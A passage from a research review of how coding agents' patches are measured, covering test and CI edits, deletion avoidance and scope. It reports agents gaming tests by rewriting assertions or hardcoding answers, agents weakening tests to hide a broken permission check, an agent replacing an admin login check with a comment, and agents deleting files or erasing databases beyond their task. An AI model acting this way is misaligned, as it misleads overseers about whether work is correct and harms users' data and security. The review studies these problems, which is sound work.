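The harness had surprisingly little effect on necessity. Goel and colleagues compared some of the models' Copilot CLI patches with the same models' patches from Claude Code, Codex CLI and two other tools, on tasks solved in both harnesses. Average necessity differed by at most 0.016. In earlier comparisons, the harness could make the same model's patches many times longer, so necessity may vary less across harnesses than patch size does. But Goel and colleagues' comparisons covered only one to six models each, and none included SWE-agent or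 OpenHands, which had produced the longest patches in the earlier studies.

### When the tests ask for too little or too much

All of these scores depend on how much of the requested work the tests check. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger tasks, Goel and colleagues found that only about half of the developers' code blocks were needed to pass the tests, a score of about 0.49, compared with about 0.60 for the two models they studied. The tests probably check a smaller part of what these larger patches do, since developers on these projects are unlikely to write half of their code for no reason.

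Tests can also require things the user never asked for, which makes unrequested code look needed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models couldn't solve reliably. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for functionality that the task description didn't mention. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues with a root-finding function. The task describes only one, but the tests cover all three. An agent that fixed only the described issue would fail, and code for the other two would count as needed.

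The true excess can be larger than the share of unneeded blocks, although Goel and colleagues treat that share as an upper bound. This happens when tests require unrequested code, or when unneeded blocks depend on each other, as in the needless renaming of `print_receipt`.

Agents may also appear to add less unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified because they have already seen the developers' patches. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the developer's patch, or exact details of the task, for some tasks. Gemini recalled one patch from the task's identification number alone. An agent that remembers a compact fix can reproduce it even if it would otherwise have added unneeded code. Agents have no clear advantage over developers on DeepSWE, whose tasks are original, but the two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to attribute this to memory.

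### Patches missing from the sample

Goel and colleagues studied only patches that passed the tests, so they missed any unneeded code that caused a failure. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a possible case from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The task was to add an option for header rows when writing a table. An agent working alone solved it with a 24-line patch. In a second setup, a reviewing agent asked what would happen if the user read a table separately. The main agent then added a method for reading tables and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line patch failed the tests. The paper attributes the failure to the additions, which it considers outside the task. A study of only successful patches would leave out the longer patch, although it is more relevant to collateral change than the shorter one.

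The sample also includes incorrect patches that passed the tests. Reverting part of an incorrect patch can still make the tests fail, so the patch can have a high necessity score. This may be true of some of the patches that Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected.

Maintainers might also object to code that a patch needs to pass the tests, for example because it duplicates a function the project already has. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models, even among patches that passed the tests. But they judged whole patches, so their decisions don't show which blocks they would have removed, or whether the tests would still pass without those blocks.

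## What do edits to tests and configuration files show?

The necessity scores cover only code, but tests and documentation account for much of the length of agents' patches. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of successful patches for SWE-bench Verified edited a test file. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits (all test edits, plus any other blocks that the task tests didn't need), code 21% and documentation 13%. On DeepSWE's feature tasks, tests made up 26% of the extra edits and code 58%.

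The type of file a patch edits is often more informative than the number of lines it changes. A line count doesn't capture that 20 lines of new tests can protect a fix for years, while one changed word in an old test can hide a bug.

### How to read a test edit

Most tests contain assertions, which are statements that must be true for the test to pass. Suppose the web shop has an active discount code, SAVE10, and an agent changes two of the shop's existing tests:

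```diff
-    assert not is_valid("save10")
+    assert is_valid("save10")

-    assert not is_valid("FAKE99")
+    assert is_valid("FAKE99")
```

The `save10` edit is correct because the old assertion required the lower-case bug, and every correct fix would fail it. The `FAKE99` edit is harmful because it allows `return bool(code)`, the fix that accepts invented codes, to pass. Both edits remove the word `not` from one line, and only someone who knows what the shop wants can tell which one is correct.

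The same ambiguity affects every kind of test edit:

| Change in the diff | Harmless explanation | Harmful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New test | It protects the fix from later changes | It passes whatever the program does |
| Changed expected value | The old value was wrong or out of date | The new value matches a bug |
| Changed input | The old input is no longer allowed | The new input avoids the bug |
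| Deleted or skipped test | The feature no longer exists | The test had found a bug |

Agents' edits to tests are mostly additions. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 fixes that agents wrote for slow code. Of these, 37% changed a test file. Among the fixes that did, 56% only added test cases, 25% only modified existing ones and 19% did both. Just three fixes removed tests.

Some modifications are also routine. Many of the test files Codex modified were stored copies of a program's expected output. Codex had regenerated these files, mostly in a single project. Regenerating them is the normal way to update them after an intended change, but if the program has a bug, this also saves the buggy output as the correct one.

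Agents often have good reason to doubt an existing test. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), OpenAI audited difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, though faults are probably less common in the rest of the benchmark.

A reviewer can narrow the search by running the old tests on the new code. If they all pass, the agent's test edits aren't hiding anything the old tests would have caught. If some fail, the reviewer needs to check only those. The old `save10` test would still cause a false alarm, but the reviewer could skip any edits that merely tidied a test.

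*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) used a similar check on four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected, since the task asked for new tests. They also removed 101 assertion lines from existing test files. This looks suspicious, but the agent's version never passed its tests while the original tests failed, and no agent marked a test to be skipped.

### Do the added tests catch bugs?

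Mutation testing measures how well tests detect bugs. A program makes many copies of working code and puts one small bug, called a mutation, in each. It might delete a statement, change a number or replace `<` with `<=`. The tests catch the bug if any test that passed on the original code fails on the altered copy.

Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 bugs in agents' patches for 271 SWE-bench tasks. The table shows the share that each set of tests caught.

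| Tests | All planted bugs | Bugs in needed code | Bugs in unneeded code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tests the agent added or edited | 68.1% | 73.2% | 31.2% |
| Task tests | 77.1% | 83.4% | 31.2% |

The agents' tests were less thorough than the task tests but much better than the existing tests in the same files. They also caught 102 bugs that the task tests missed, or 5.2% of the total. Many of the extra lines in agents' patches are useful, so a measure that counts them as bloat would penalise agents for good practice.

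However, mutation testing assumes the agent's code is correct and measures only whether a test detects changes to it. The harmful `FAKE99` test would score well because it fails when a mutation makes the shop reject the invented code.

Tests can also make unneeded code harder to remove. Among patches that contained both test edits and unneeded code, 37.8% of the test blocks used names found only in the unneeded code. If a reviewer deleted that code, those tests would fail, so the code would appear to be needed.

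Agents rarely show that their tests detect the original bug. In 52% of the patches with test edits, the agent wrote all the tests after its last necessary code edit. Only 8.7% of the logs contain a test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards. The other tests may still be good, but some might have passed without the fix.

Agents sometimes add tests that check nothing. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark based on a numerical computing framework, used two language models to look for such tests, for existing tests that the agent had weakened, and for empty patches. These problems appeared in at most 1.5% of runs for five of the seven agents, but in 17.0% for Qwen3 and 5.4% for Gemini 3.1, mainly because of empty tests. TensorBench grades a patch with the tests as the agent left them, so these problems can inflate the scores.

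Mocks can weaken tests in a subtler way. A mock is a simple stand-in for a real component, such as a fake payment service that approves every payment. Mocks make tests faster, but a test that replaces too much of the program may check very little of it. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that touched tests, compared with 26% for other authors. The additional mocks were not necessarily inappropriate.

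### How often do agents cheat to pass tests?

SWE-bench restores the test files before grading, so rewriting a test to accept a bug doesn't change an agent's score, and the scores can't show how often agents do this.

Restoring the files can penalise innocent edits. In the first version of SWE-bench Pro, the grading software couldn't install its own tests if the agent had edited one of the same supporting files. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs to this fault, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which corrected it.

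*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating directly by giving agents tasks whose tests contradict the written description. In "one-off" tasks, one expected value is wrong, while "conflicting" tasks add an assertion that contradicts an existing one. An agent cannot pass honestly, so every pass counts as cheating. The agents could edit the tests, but they were told not to, and to stop and report any test that seemed wrong.

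The tasks came from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. The table includes results from two later studies that tested newer models on the same tasks.

| Study | Model | Tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one-off | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 50% |
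| Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap* | Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 29% |
| Liang and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 18% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 2.9% |
| Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 21.7% |
| Ghosh | Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 2.8% |
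| Ghosh | Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds | 1.7% |

The rates depend heavily on the agent's instructions and options. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks was 54%. It rose to 66% with less strict instructions and fell to 9% when the agent could end the task by asking for human help. That option changed Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

Agents can also cheat without editing a test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In the newer Claude models that Liang and colleagues studied, test edits accounted for 67% of cheating runs, or 18% of all runs.

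Some of the SWE-bench tasks are also defective because the altered test file is itself broken, for example because it won't compile. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones for this reason. The original quality check only confirmed that the developer's patch and an empty patch both failed, so it would not have removed such tasks. The published rates may therefore be somewhat inaccurate.

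### The same edit in the wrong place

Agents that keep notes between sessions can learn from legitimate work to edit tests. Liang and colleagues gave five Claude models a series of maintenance tasks in which the program was correct and the test was out of date, so updating the test was the right repair. The agents kept notes on what they learned. With notes from ten such sessions, they edited tests in 36% of conflicting SWE-bench runs, up from 18%. Opus 4.8's overall cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's barely changed.

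The researchers then tested the reverse situation in 50 new cases, where the test was correct and the program had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The agents couldn't edit the program, so they should have left the test failing and reported the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 instead changed the test to hide the defect in 82% of runs with notes and 3% of runs without them.

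Across the five models, 79% of the weakened tests had a new expected value that matched the defect, and nearly all the rest had a different input. None of these agents deleted a test or an assertion, so a check for missing tests would have found nothing. A test rewritten to expect the defective result will also fail if someone later repairs the safeguard.

### Test tampering in ordinary tasks

Impossible tasks show what agents do when they can't succeed honestly, so rates measured on them shouldn't be applied to everyday work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) instead used 154 difficult LiveCodeBench problems, nearly all of which could be solved honestly, and flagged any edit to the test files.

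On the 145 problems with clear requirements, Codex and Claude Code never edited the test files. Gemini CLI modified the test script in one problem and deleted it in 3.4%. Its solutions to those problems were all correct, and Gabor and colleagues think the deletions came from a habit of cleaning up temporary files. Codex and Claude Code hardcoded answers to specific test cases in 0.7% and 2.1% of problems, respectively. Flagging test edits therefore raised false alarms about correct programs and missed the hardcoded ones.

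### One line that affects every later build

Configuration files determine how a project builds, tests and releases its code. Many projects use continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change. On GitHub, a workflow file lists the commands to run. If an agent changes the web shop's workflow from running all the tests in `tests/` to running only those in `tests/unit`, the footprint is one line added and one deleted, but CI will skip the other tests for this and every later pull request. The effect lasts even if the agent had a good reason for the edit, such as a test that needs an unavailable payment service.

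Agents don't often edit configuration files. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 711,923 file changes in agents' pull requests. Only 3.25% were to files in YAML, a common configuration format, and about a third of those (roughly 1.1% of all file changes) concerned CI.

Continuous integration (CI) edits often accompany changes to the program. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests from mid-2025, taken from two datasets. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both the application and the files used to test or deploy it, compared with 3.3% of the humans'. Of these mixed pull requests by agents, 47% in one dataset and 64% in the other changed only one infrastructure file, usually a CI workflow.

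This combination weakens the usual evidence that a patch works. If a pull request changes the workflow that tests it, it may pass only because the workflow now checks less. Someone would have to read the change to tell, but in a matched sample, 43% to 56% of the mixed agent pull requests were merged with no comment or review from anyone but the author. The figure was 19% for similar human pull requests, which were available in only one of the datasets.

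A short edit to a dependency file can also have wide effects, because one line can add an outside package and every package it relies on. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) analysed 117,062 dependency changes by agents and humans. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known security flaw 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for humans. A safe version was already available for about 87% of the agents' flawed choices.

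Agents and humans did different tasks, so agents may not be worse at the same job. But in total, agents' changes introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while human changes fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. A benchmark's tests would usually pass with either the vulnerable or the safe version of a package, so they wouldn't detect the vulnerability.

Edits to permission settings and agent instruction files can have similarly lasting effects. A permission setting might let every later CI run publish a new release. An instruction file tells agents how to work in a repository, so a line such as "update tests that disagree with the code" would apply to every later session. The notes in the experiment by Liang and colleagues show how much harm such a rule can do outside the situation it came from. None of the three configuration studies counts edits to these settings and instructions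 separately, so we can't tell from them how often agents make such edits.

### Flagging patches by file path

A project can require extra review for any patch that changes files in certain paths. GitHub supports this with a CODEOWNERS file, which lists the people responsible for each part of a repository. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that projects turn off automatic merging for workflow and deployment folders and require approval from someone other than the author.

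For CI files, the number of alarms seems manageable. In the data Ghaleb used, such a rule would have flagged 2,383 of about 33,600 pull requests, or 7%. Most of the flagged changes would probably be sound. Maintainers merged 67.8% of the pull requests with CI edits and 71.8% of the others, and automatic builds succeeded about equally often, at 75.6% and 74.9%. The build results are weak evidence, though, because an edited workflow can change what counts as success. Reading 7% of pull requests is reasonable because it helps protect the checks that all the others rely on.

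The same rule works badly for tests. It would have flagged 81.5% of the successful SWE-bench patches that Goel and colleagues studied, and the result would have depended mostly on the model. GPT-6 Astra edited tests in all 400 of its patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367. If agents wrote 1,000 patches, of which 815 edited a test and ten of those weakened one, only about one flag in 80 would be justified, and reviewers would soon ignore them.

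Flagging only changes to existing tests would reduce the share of flagged fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* from 37% to about 17%. Running the old tests on the new code could reduce it further, but that requires being able to run both versions of the project.

Path rules also depend on where a project keeps its settings. Many Python projects store test settings in `pyproject.toml`, along with the project's version number and dependencies. A rule that covers only the test folder would miss changes to the test settings, while one that includes `pyproject.toml` would flag every routine version update.

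A rule based on file paths cannot detect a cheat in a file that the agent was supposed to edit. All the cheats Ghosh recorded on the impossible tasks were special cases in the solution, and none left an edited test behind.

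## What unwanted changes can a small patch contain?

How much harm a patch does depends on what the changed code controls. In one task from Qu and colleagues, the user asked Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make a test pass that was failing with the message "unauthorized". The agent rewrote the function that protects the program's admin panel. It reported that the old version turned everyone away, so the function may well have needed a repair. But the new version lets everyone in, because it has only a comment saying that a check would go there.

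This edit changes a few lines in a relevant file, so a limit on patch size would allow it. The same limit would allow a one-line change that stops CI from running half the tests. The edit would also look necessary, because reverting it would bring the error back.

### Passing the tests by deleting functionality

Researchers met this problem long before language models wrote patches. The repair programs GenProg, RSRepair and AE tried many edits to faulty software and accepted any version that passed the tests. GenProg was reported to fix 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the three programs' patches and found that many didn't produce the right output even on the test inputs. Some test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error.

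Most of the patches that passed were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early.

| System | Patches that really passed | Equivalent to one deletion | Bugs fixed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 37 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 27 | 22 | 3 of 105 |

Some of these patches removed features that users wanted, and others introduced buffer overflows. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, in both cases at least as many as any of the other systems.

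GenProg produced simple patches for bugs that developers had needed complex patches to fix. The simple patches were wrong, which explained a difference researchers had asked about in earlier papers. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with corrected scripts and better tests on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, it produced no patches. A patch much shorter than the developer's can therefore be a sign of an incorrect fix.

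Trimming a patch doesn't ensure that it is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which patches still failed independent tests after the researchers had minimized them. It also cites work by Long and Rinard on two later repair systems, where incorrect candidate edits that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

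### How PatchDiff compares two patches

Language models write far better patches than GenProg did, but tests still miss many of their mistakes. The tool PatchDiff, from Wang and colleagues, looks for these mistakes by comparing an agent's patch with the developer's patch for the same issue:

1. Run the project's tests and record the chain of calls from each test to any function that either patch modifies. The first function in the chain that isn't part of a test becomes a target.
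2. Choose up to ten targets, preferring those closest to the modified code. For each one, show a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and ask for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. If a test fails with both patches, let the model repair it, up to twice.
4. Run each remaining test 20 times with each patch. Keep it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

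For the web shop, a useful test would try an invented discount code. The developer's version rejects the code and `return bool(code)` accepts it.

Wang and colleagues applied PatchDiff to 877 patches that came from three agents and had passed SWE-bench's tests. It found a difference in behaviour for 260 of them (29.6%). Of these, 215 had also passed every other test in the repository, so running more of the existing tests would not have exposed them.

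A difference isn't always a mistake. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect: fixes the issue but breaks something else | 11 |
| Incorrect: fixes only part of the issue | 6 |
| Incorrect: fixes the issue but adds an irrelevant change | 3 |
| Incorrect: contains a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

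One of the patches with an irrelevant change was meant to correct how Django removes an entry from a dictionary. The agent did that, but it also repeated another line of code, which put duplicate items in a list. The extra line is clearly a collateral change, but it barely affects the size of the patch.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that about 11% of the 877 patches are incorrect. This counts every uncertain patch as acceptable. If all the uncertain ones were wrong, the estimate would be about 31%.

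Surplus changes accounted for the differences in 21 of the 77 patches. In 36, the agent and the developer had changed the same behaviour in slightly different ways, in 16 they had taken unrelated approaches, and in four the agent had left something out. Surplus changes caused eight of the 22 clear errors, so removing all the surplus code would still have left most of the incorrect patches incorrect.

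Later work by Yu and colleagues supports this. Their stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified and lowered the top agent's resolve rate from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Most of the others mishandled a data type or a boundary value.

Even a patch that closely resembles the developer's can be wrong. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a method that makes a small edit inside the developer's patch and keeps the result if it behaves differently but still passes the original tests. One example comes from Django's `escape` function, which makes text safe to show on a web page. The tests check what `escape` returns but don't check `urlize`, which relies on it, so the altered patch passes even though it changes how Django processes web addresses.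 Its footprint and location would look normal by any measure that uses the developer's patch as a reference.

### Code that the agent should have removed

A patch can also change too little. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the tendency to keep code that an edit should remove "deletion avoidance". They measure it by deletion recall, the share of the developer's deleted lines that the model also deleted:

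$$R_{t,m} = \frac{|G_t \cap M_{t,m}|}{|G_t|}$$

Here $G_t$ is the set of lines that the developer deleted in task $t$, and $M_{t,m}$ is the set that model $m$ deleted. If the developer deleted four lines and the model deleted three of those and two others, recall is 3/4. The measure excludes test files and lines that the developer only moved within the same function, class or module.

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared five models in the OpenHands harness on 197 SWE-bench Verified tasks that all five had solved. Average recall of the developer's deletions ranged from 65.2% for Kimi K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. The median was 100% for every model, so on at least half of the tasks each model deleted everything the developer had deleted.

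Across all the lines that developers deleted, the models edited the correct file for more than 92% and the correct function, class or module for 68% to 74%, but deleted the exact line for only 45% to 52%.

Low recall can be harmless. The shop's developer fixed the lower-case bug by editing the line `return code in ACTIVE_CODES`, which counts as deleting it. An agent could insert `code = code.upper()` just above that line instead. This fix is equally good, but its recall is 0.

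Ebrahimi and colleagues had a language model classify 1,703 passing patches. In 29.0% of them, the agent kept the logic that the developer had removed, adding a condition or bypass around it. The researchers call this pattern "Guard-and-Go".

Suppose the shop has an outdated rule that rejects discount codes longer than eight characters, and a customer complains that SUMMER2026 doesn't work. The developer deletes the rule:

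```diff
-    if len(code) > 8:
-        return False
```

An agent makes an exception instead:

```diff
-    if len(code) > 8:
+    if len(code) > 8 and code != "SUMMER2026":
```

Both patches change two lines and make SUMMER2026 work, but the agent's patch will reject the next long code. A footprint counts only what the agent changed, so it can't include an old rule that the agent wrongly left alone.

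Guard-and-Go patches were larger than the developer's in 61% of cases, the same size in 10% and smaller in 29%. The share that were larger varied widely by model. It was 98% for GLM-4.6 but only 33% for Opus 4.5, so checking whether a patch is larger than the developer's would miss most of the Opus cases.

### Testing whether the old code is gone

SWE-bench's tests rarely check that old code has been removed. Ebrahimi and colleagues added such checks to 34 tasks and had four newer models attempt them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 136 attempts, 63.2% passed the original tests, but only 41.9% also passed the new checks. About a third of the patches that passed the original tests kept code that the developer had removed.

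The drop would probably be much smaller across the whole benchmark. The researchers chose the 34 tasks from those where deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch, and they excluded deletions that the existing tests already covered. The new checks also examine the source code without running it, so a patch fails even if it keeps the old lines for a good reason.

To study deletion separately, Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks from real commits. In each task, the only correct edit is to remove code from one file. They deliberately chose hard cases. In a typical task, the model has to delete 34 lines in four separate places from a file of about 1,550 lines, following an instruction of about eight words.

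Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 74%, and the weakest of the 12 models on 18%. In about 70% of the failures, the model didn't delete all the code it was supposed to. GPT-5.6 Sol more often deleted too much.

Explicitly telling the models to delete the code rather than work around it changed success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points. Giving them the exact lines to delete helped much more, and raised Opus 4.8 to 97.7% on comparable tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about a fifth of the time, mostly because it also deleted or changed other code. Choosing to delete code and limiting the deletion to the right lines therefore seem to be separate skills.

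Ebrahimi and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and included 12,821 examples of deletion, about 0.7% of the training text, in the data for one of them. The extra examples raised that version's success rate on CanItDelete from 6.5% to 13.7% and its SWE-bench Verified score from 25.4% to 30.7%. The share of CanItDelete tasks with incomplete deletions fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, but the share with excessive deletions rose from 10.6% to 16.8%. They tested only one small model, so it's unclear whether larger ones would benefit.

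### Damage that the diff doesn't show

Some of the worst things an agent can do leave the patch unchanged. Qu and colleagues studied "overeager" actions, in which an agent given an innocent task writes something or reads sensitive data without permission. Their benchmark has 500 scenarios, each with a harmless way to complete the task and one or more traps, such as a file the agent shouldn't delete. Before accepting a scenario, they confirmed that a scripted careful agent would trigger fewer traps than a scripted reckless one.

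The agents ran without confirmation prompts, so nobody could stop a bad command. To capture everything the agents did, the study logged shell commands and the agents' own tool calls, and compared the files before and after each run. The table shows the share of runs in which an agent triggered at least one trap.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
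| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 went out of bounds about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, so the harness can matter more than the model. Qu and colleagues say the rates in OpenHands are low because it asks before it continues. The true rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table, because when two people reviewed 50 runs, they confirmed only 19 of the 25 that the automatic rules had flagged and found none that the rules had missed.

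A diff doesn't show the deletion of a file that git never recorded, and git can't restore that file either. The patch would therefore be empty if the credentials file that agents deleted in the folder-tidying task had never been recorded. If git had tracked the file, the diff would have shown the loss, and a developer could have restored the file with one command.

The next table lists some other actions and whether each would appear in a diff of git-tracked files. The first five are based on traps or actions that the benchmark covers.

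| Action | In the diff? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a login check with a comment | Yes | It edits a tracked file |
| Deleting a tracked file marked "do not delete" | Yes | Every line appears as deleted |
| Searching the user's command history for a password | No | Reading changes no file |
| Overwriting or deleting a branch on the server | No | The files in the patch stay the same |
| Installing a package for the whole computer | No | The package is outside the repository |
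| Erasing a live database | No | The data are outside the repository |

The last kind of damage has happened in practice. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and an agent in the code editor Cursor that erased PocketOS's production database and its backup in 2026. Finding such actions requires a record of what the agent did as well as the code it returned.

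### Does it help to state the scope?

Users rarely list everything an agent mustn't touch. To test whether this matters, Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on 76 scenarios, with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. The rest of the prompt was identical.

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
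| MiniMax M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |

These large differences may not be typical. In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and the traps, GLM-4.6's rate was 11.8% with an explicit limit and 14.4% with no indication of scope. For MiniMax, the rates were 10.1% and 13.2%. Differences that small could be due to chance. Results on the smaller set were also unstable. MiniMax's rate without a stated scope was only 6.6% when the researchers repeated the test with a different random seed.

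Stating the scope takes little effort and probably helps, but it's unclear how much. It can also make a benchmark too easy, because an agent told exactly what it may change no longer has to infer this from context.

### Small edits that make the user's decision

Sometimes the request doesn't fully specify what the program should do, so the agent has to choose. Wang and colleagues could not judge 51 of their 77 patches for this reason. In one case, Matplotlib, a plotting library, crashed when users tried to save certain figures to a file. The developer's patch and the agent's patch both stop the crash, but only the developer's keeps a figure linked to the canvas it is drawn on after the user loads it again. The issue didn't mention the canvas.

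A small experiment in August 2026 tested whether agents would ask where to make a change. In the invented program, a returns queue and a warehouse queue shared a function for reading priorities. The task was to support a new priority called "expedite". An agent could add it to the returns queue alone or to the shared function, which would also affect the warehouse queue.

When the instructions made clear whether a local or a shared change was right, the agents chose correctly in all 12 runs of the first test. In nine other runs, neither the request nor the code showed which was right, and the agents had a tool for asking the user. They asked and stopped in five of these runs. In the other four, they went ahead without asking, making the local change twice and the shared change twice. All four patches passed every test.

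Nine runs of one artificial task can't show how often this happens in real work. The three set-ups also used different models and harnesses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Asking has a drawback too. Nobody answered in the five runs where the agent asked, so the feature stayed unfinished.

The more local edit isn't necessarily safer. If the company wants to expedite only returns, changing the shared function could disrupt the warehouse. But if it wants the new priority everywhere, editing only the returns queue leaves the warehouse without it, and developers have two sets of priority rules to maintain.

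## Can models be made to edit less without losing correctness?

A team can ask a model for a smaller edit, train it to prefer smaller edits, or trim the patch afterwards. In tests on single functions, asking and training both made edits smaller, usually without lowering the pass rate. Trimming also works on patches for whole repositories, but every trimming method that doesn't rely on the benchmark's own tests breaks some patches that had passed.

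### Asking for a smaller edit

Zhu and colleagues tested whether asking models to preserve the original code would reduce unnecessary edits on their 400 functions with planted bugs. One version of the prompt ended "Fix and complete my function", and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the extra clause lowered the average excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131. Added cognitive complexity fell by 27%, and the average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points to 83.7%.

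The table shows five of the models, all with reasoning.

| Model | Pass rate without the clause | Pass rate with it | Excess without the clause | Excess with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 93.0% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 87.7% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.0% | 78.2% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 81.0% | 0.39 | 0.23 |

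The pass rate rose in 40 of the 50 combinations, perhaps because a model that rewrites less code has fewer chances to break it. But even with the clause, GPT-5.5 had more than twice the excess of Opus 4.7 without it.

Stricter wording can reduce the excess further, as Zhu and colleagues found with Qwen3-14B.

| Request | Pass rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of edit size | 79.0% | 0.123 |
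| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within three changed lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit resulted in the least excess editing, but every known fix in this benchmark changes at most two lines, so the limit never ruled out a correct answer. Someone fixing a new bug doesn't know in advance how many lines the fix will take.

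In other tests, asking models for smaller edits had mixed effects on correctness. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, asked for minimal changes to faulty programs in Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. Both models made smaller edits, but GPT-4's pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 56.7% to 68.0%. The share of GPT-4's attempts that passed and were no larger than the reference fix rose from 2% to 22%.

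In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B a similar request on the Java bugs in Defects4J. The pass rate rose from 5.8% to 8.3%, but the average edit grew slightly, from 143 to 149 characters. That average covers only the bugs the model fixed, so it may have grown because the extra bugs fixed with the request needed longer edits.

### Why a comparison of systems seems to disagree

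In the survey of 28 systems by Luo and colleagues, those with an explicit instruction to keep patches small changed an average of 209% more lines than the developers did. Systems with no such instruction averaged 191% more, and those with only an implicit hint averaged 50% more. Asking for small patches doesn't seem to work.

But Luo and colleagues' comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the systems they compared also differ in their models, tools and harnesses. Zhu and colleagues changed one clause and kept the model, the bug and the tests the same. Developers whose agent writes bloated patches have the most reason to add an instruction against it, so systems with the instruction could have large patches even if it helps.

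The tasks may matter too. An agent working in a repository can create scripts and fail to delete them, which doesn't arise when a model repairs a single function. Asking the agent to preserve existing code may not prevent these leftover files.

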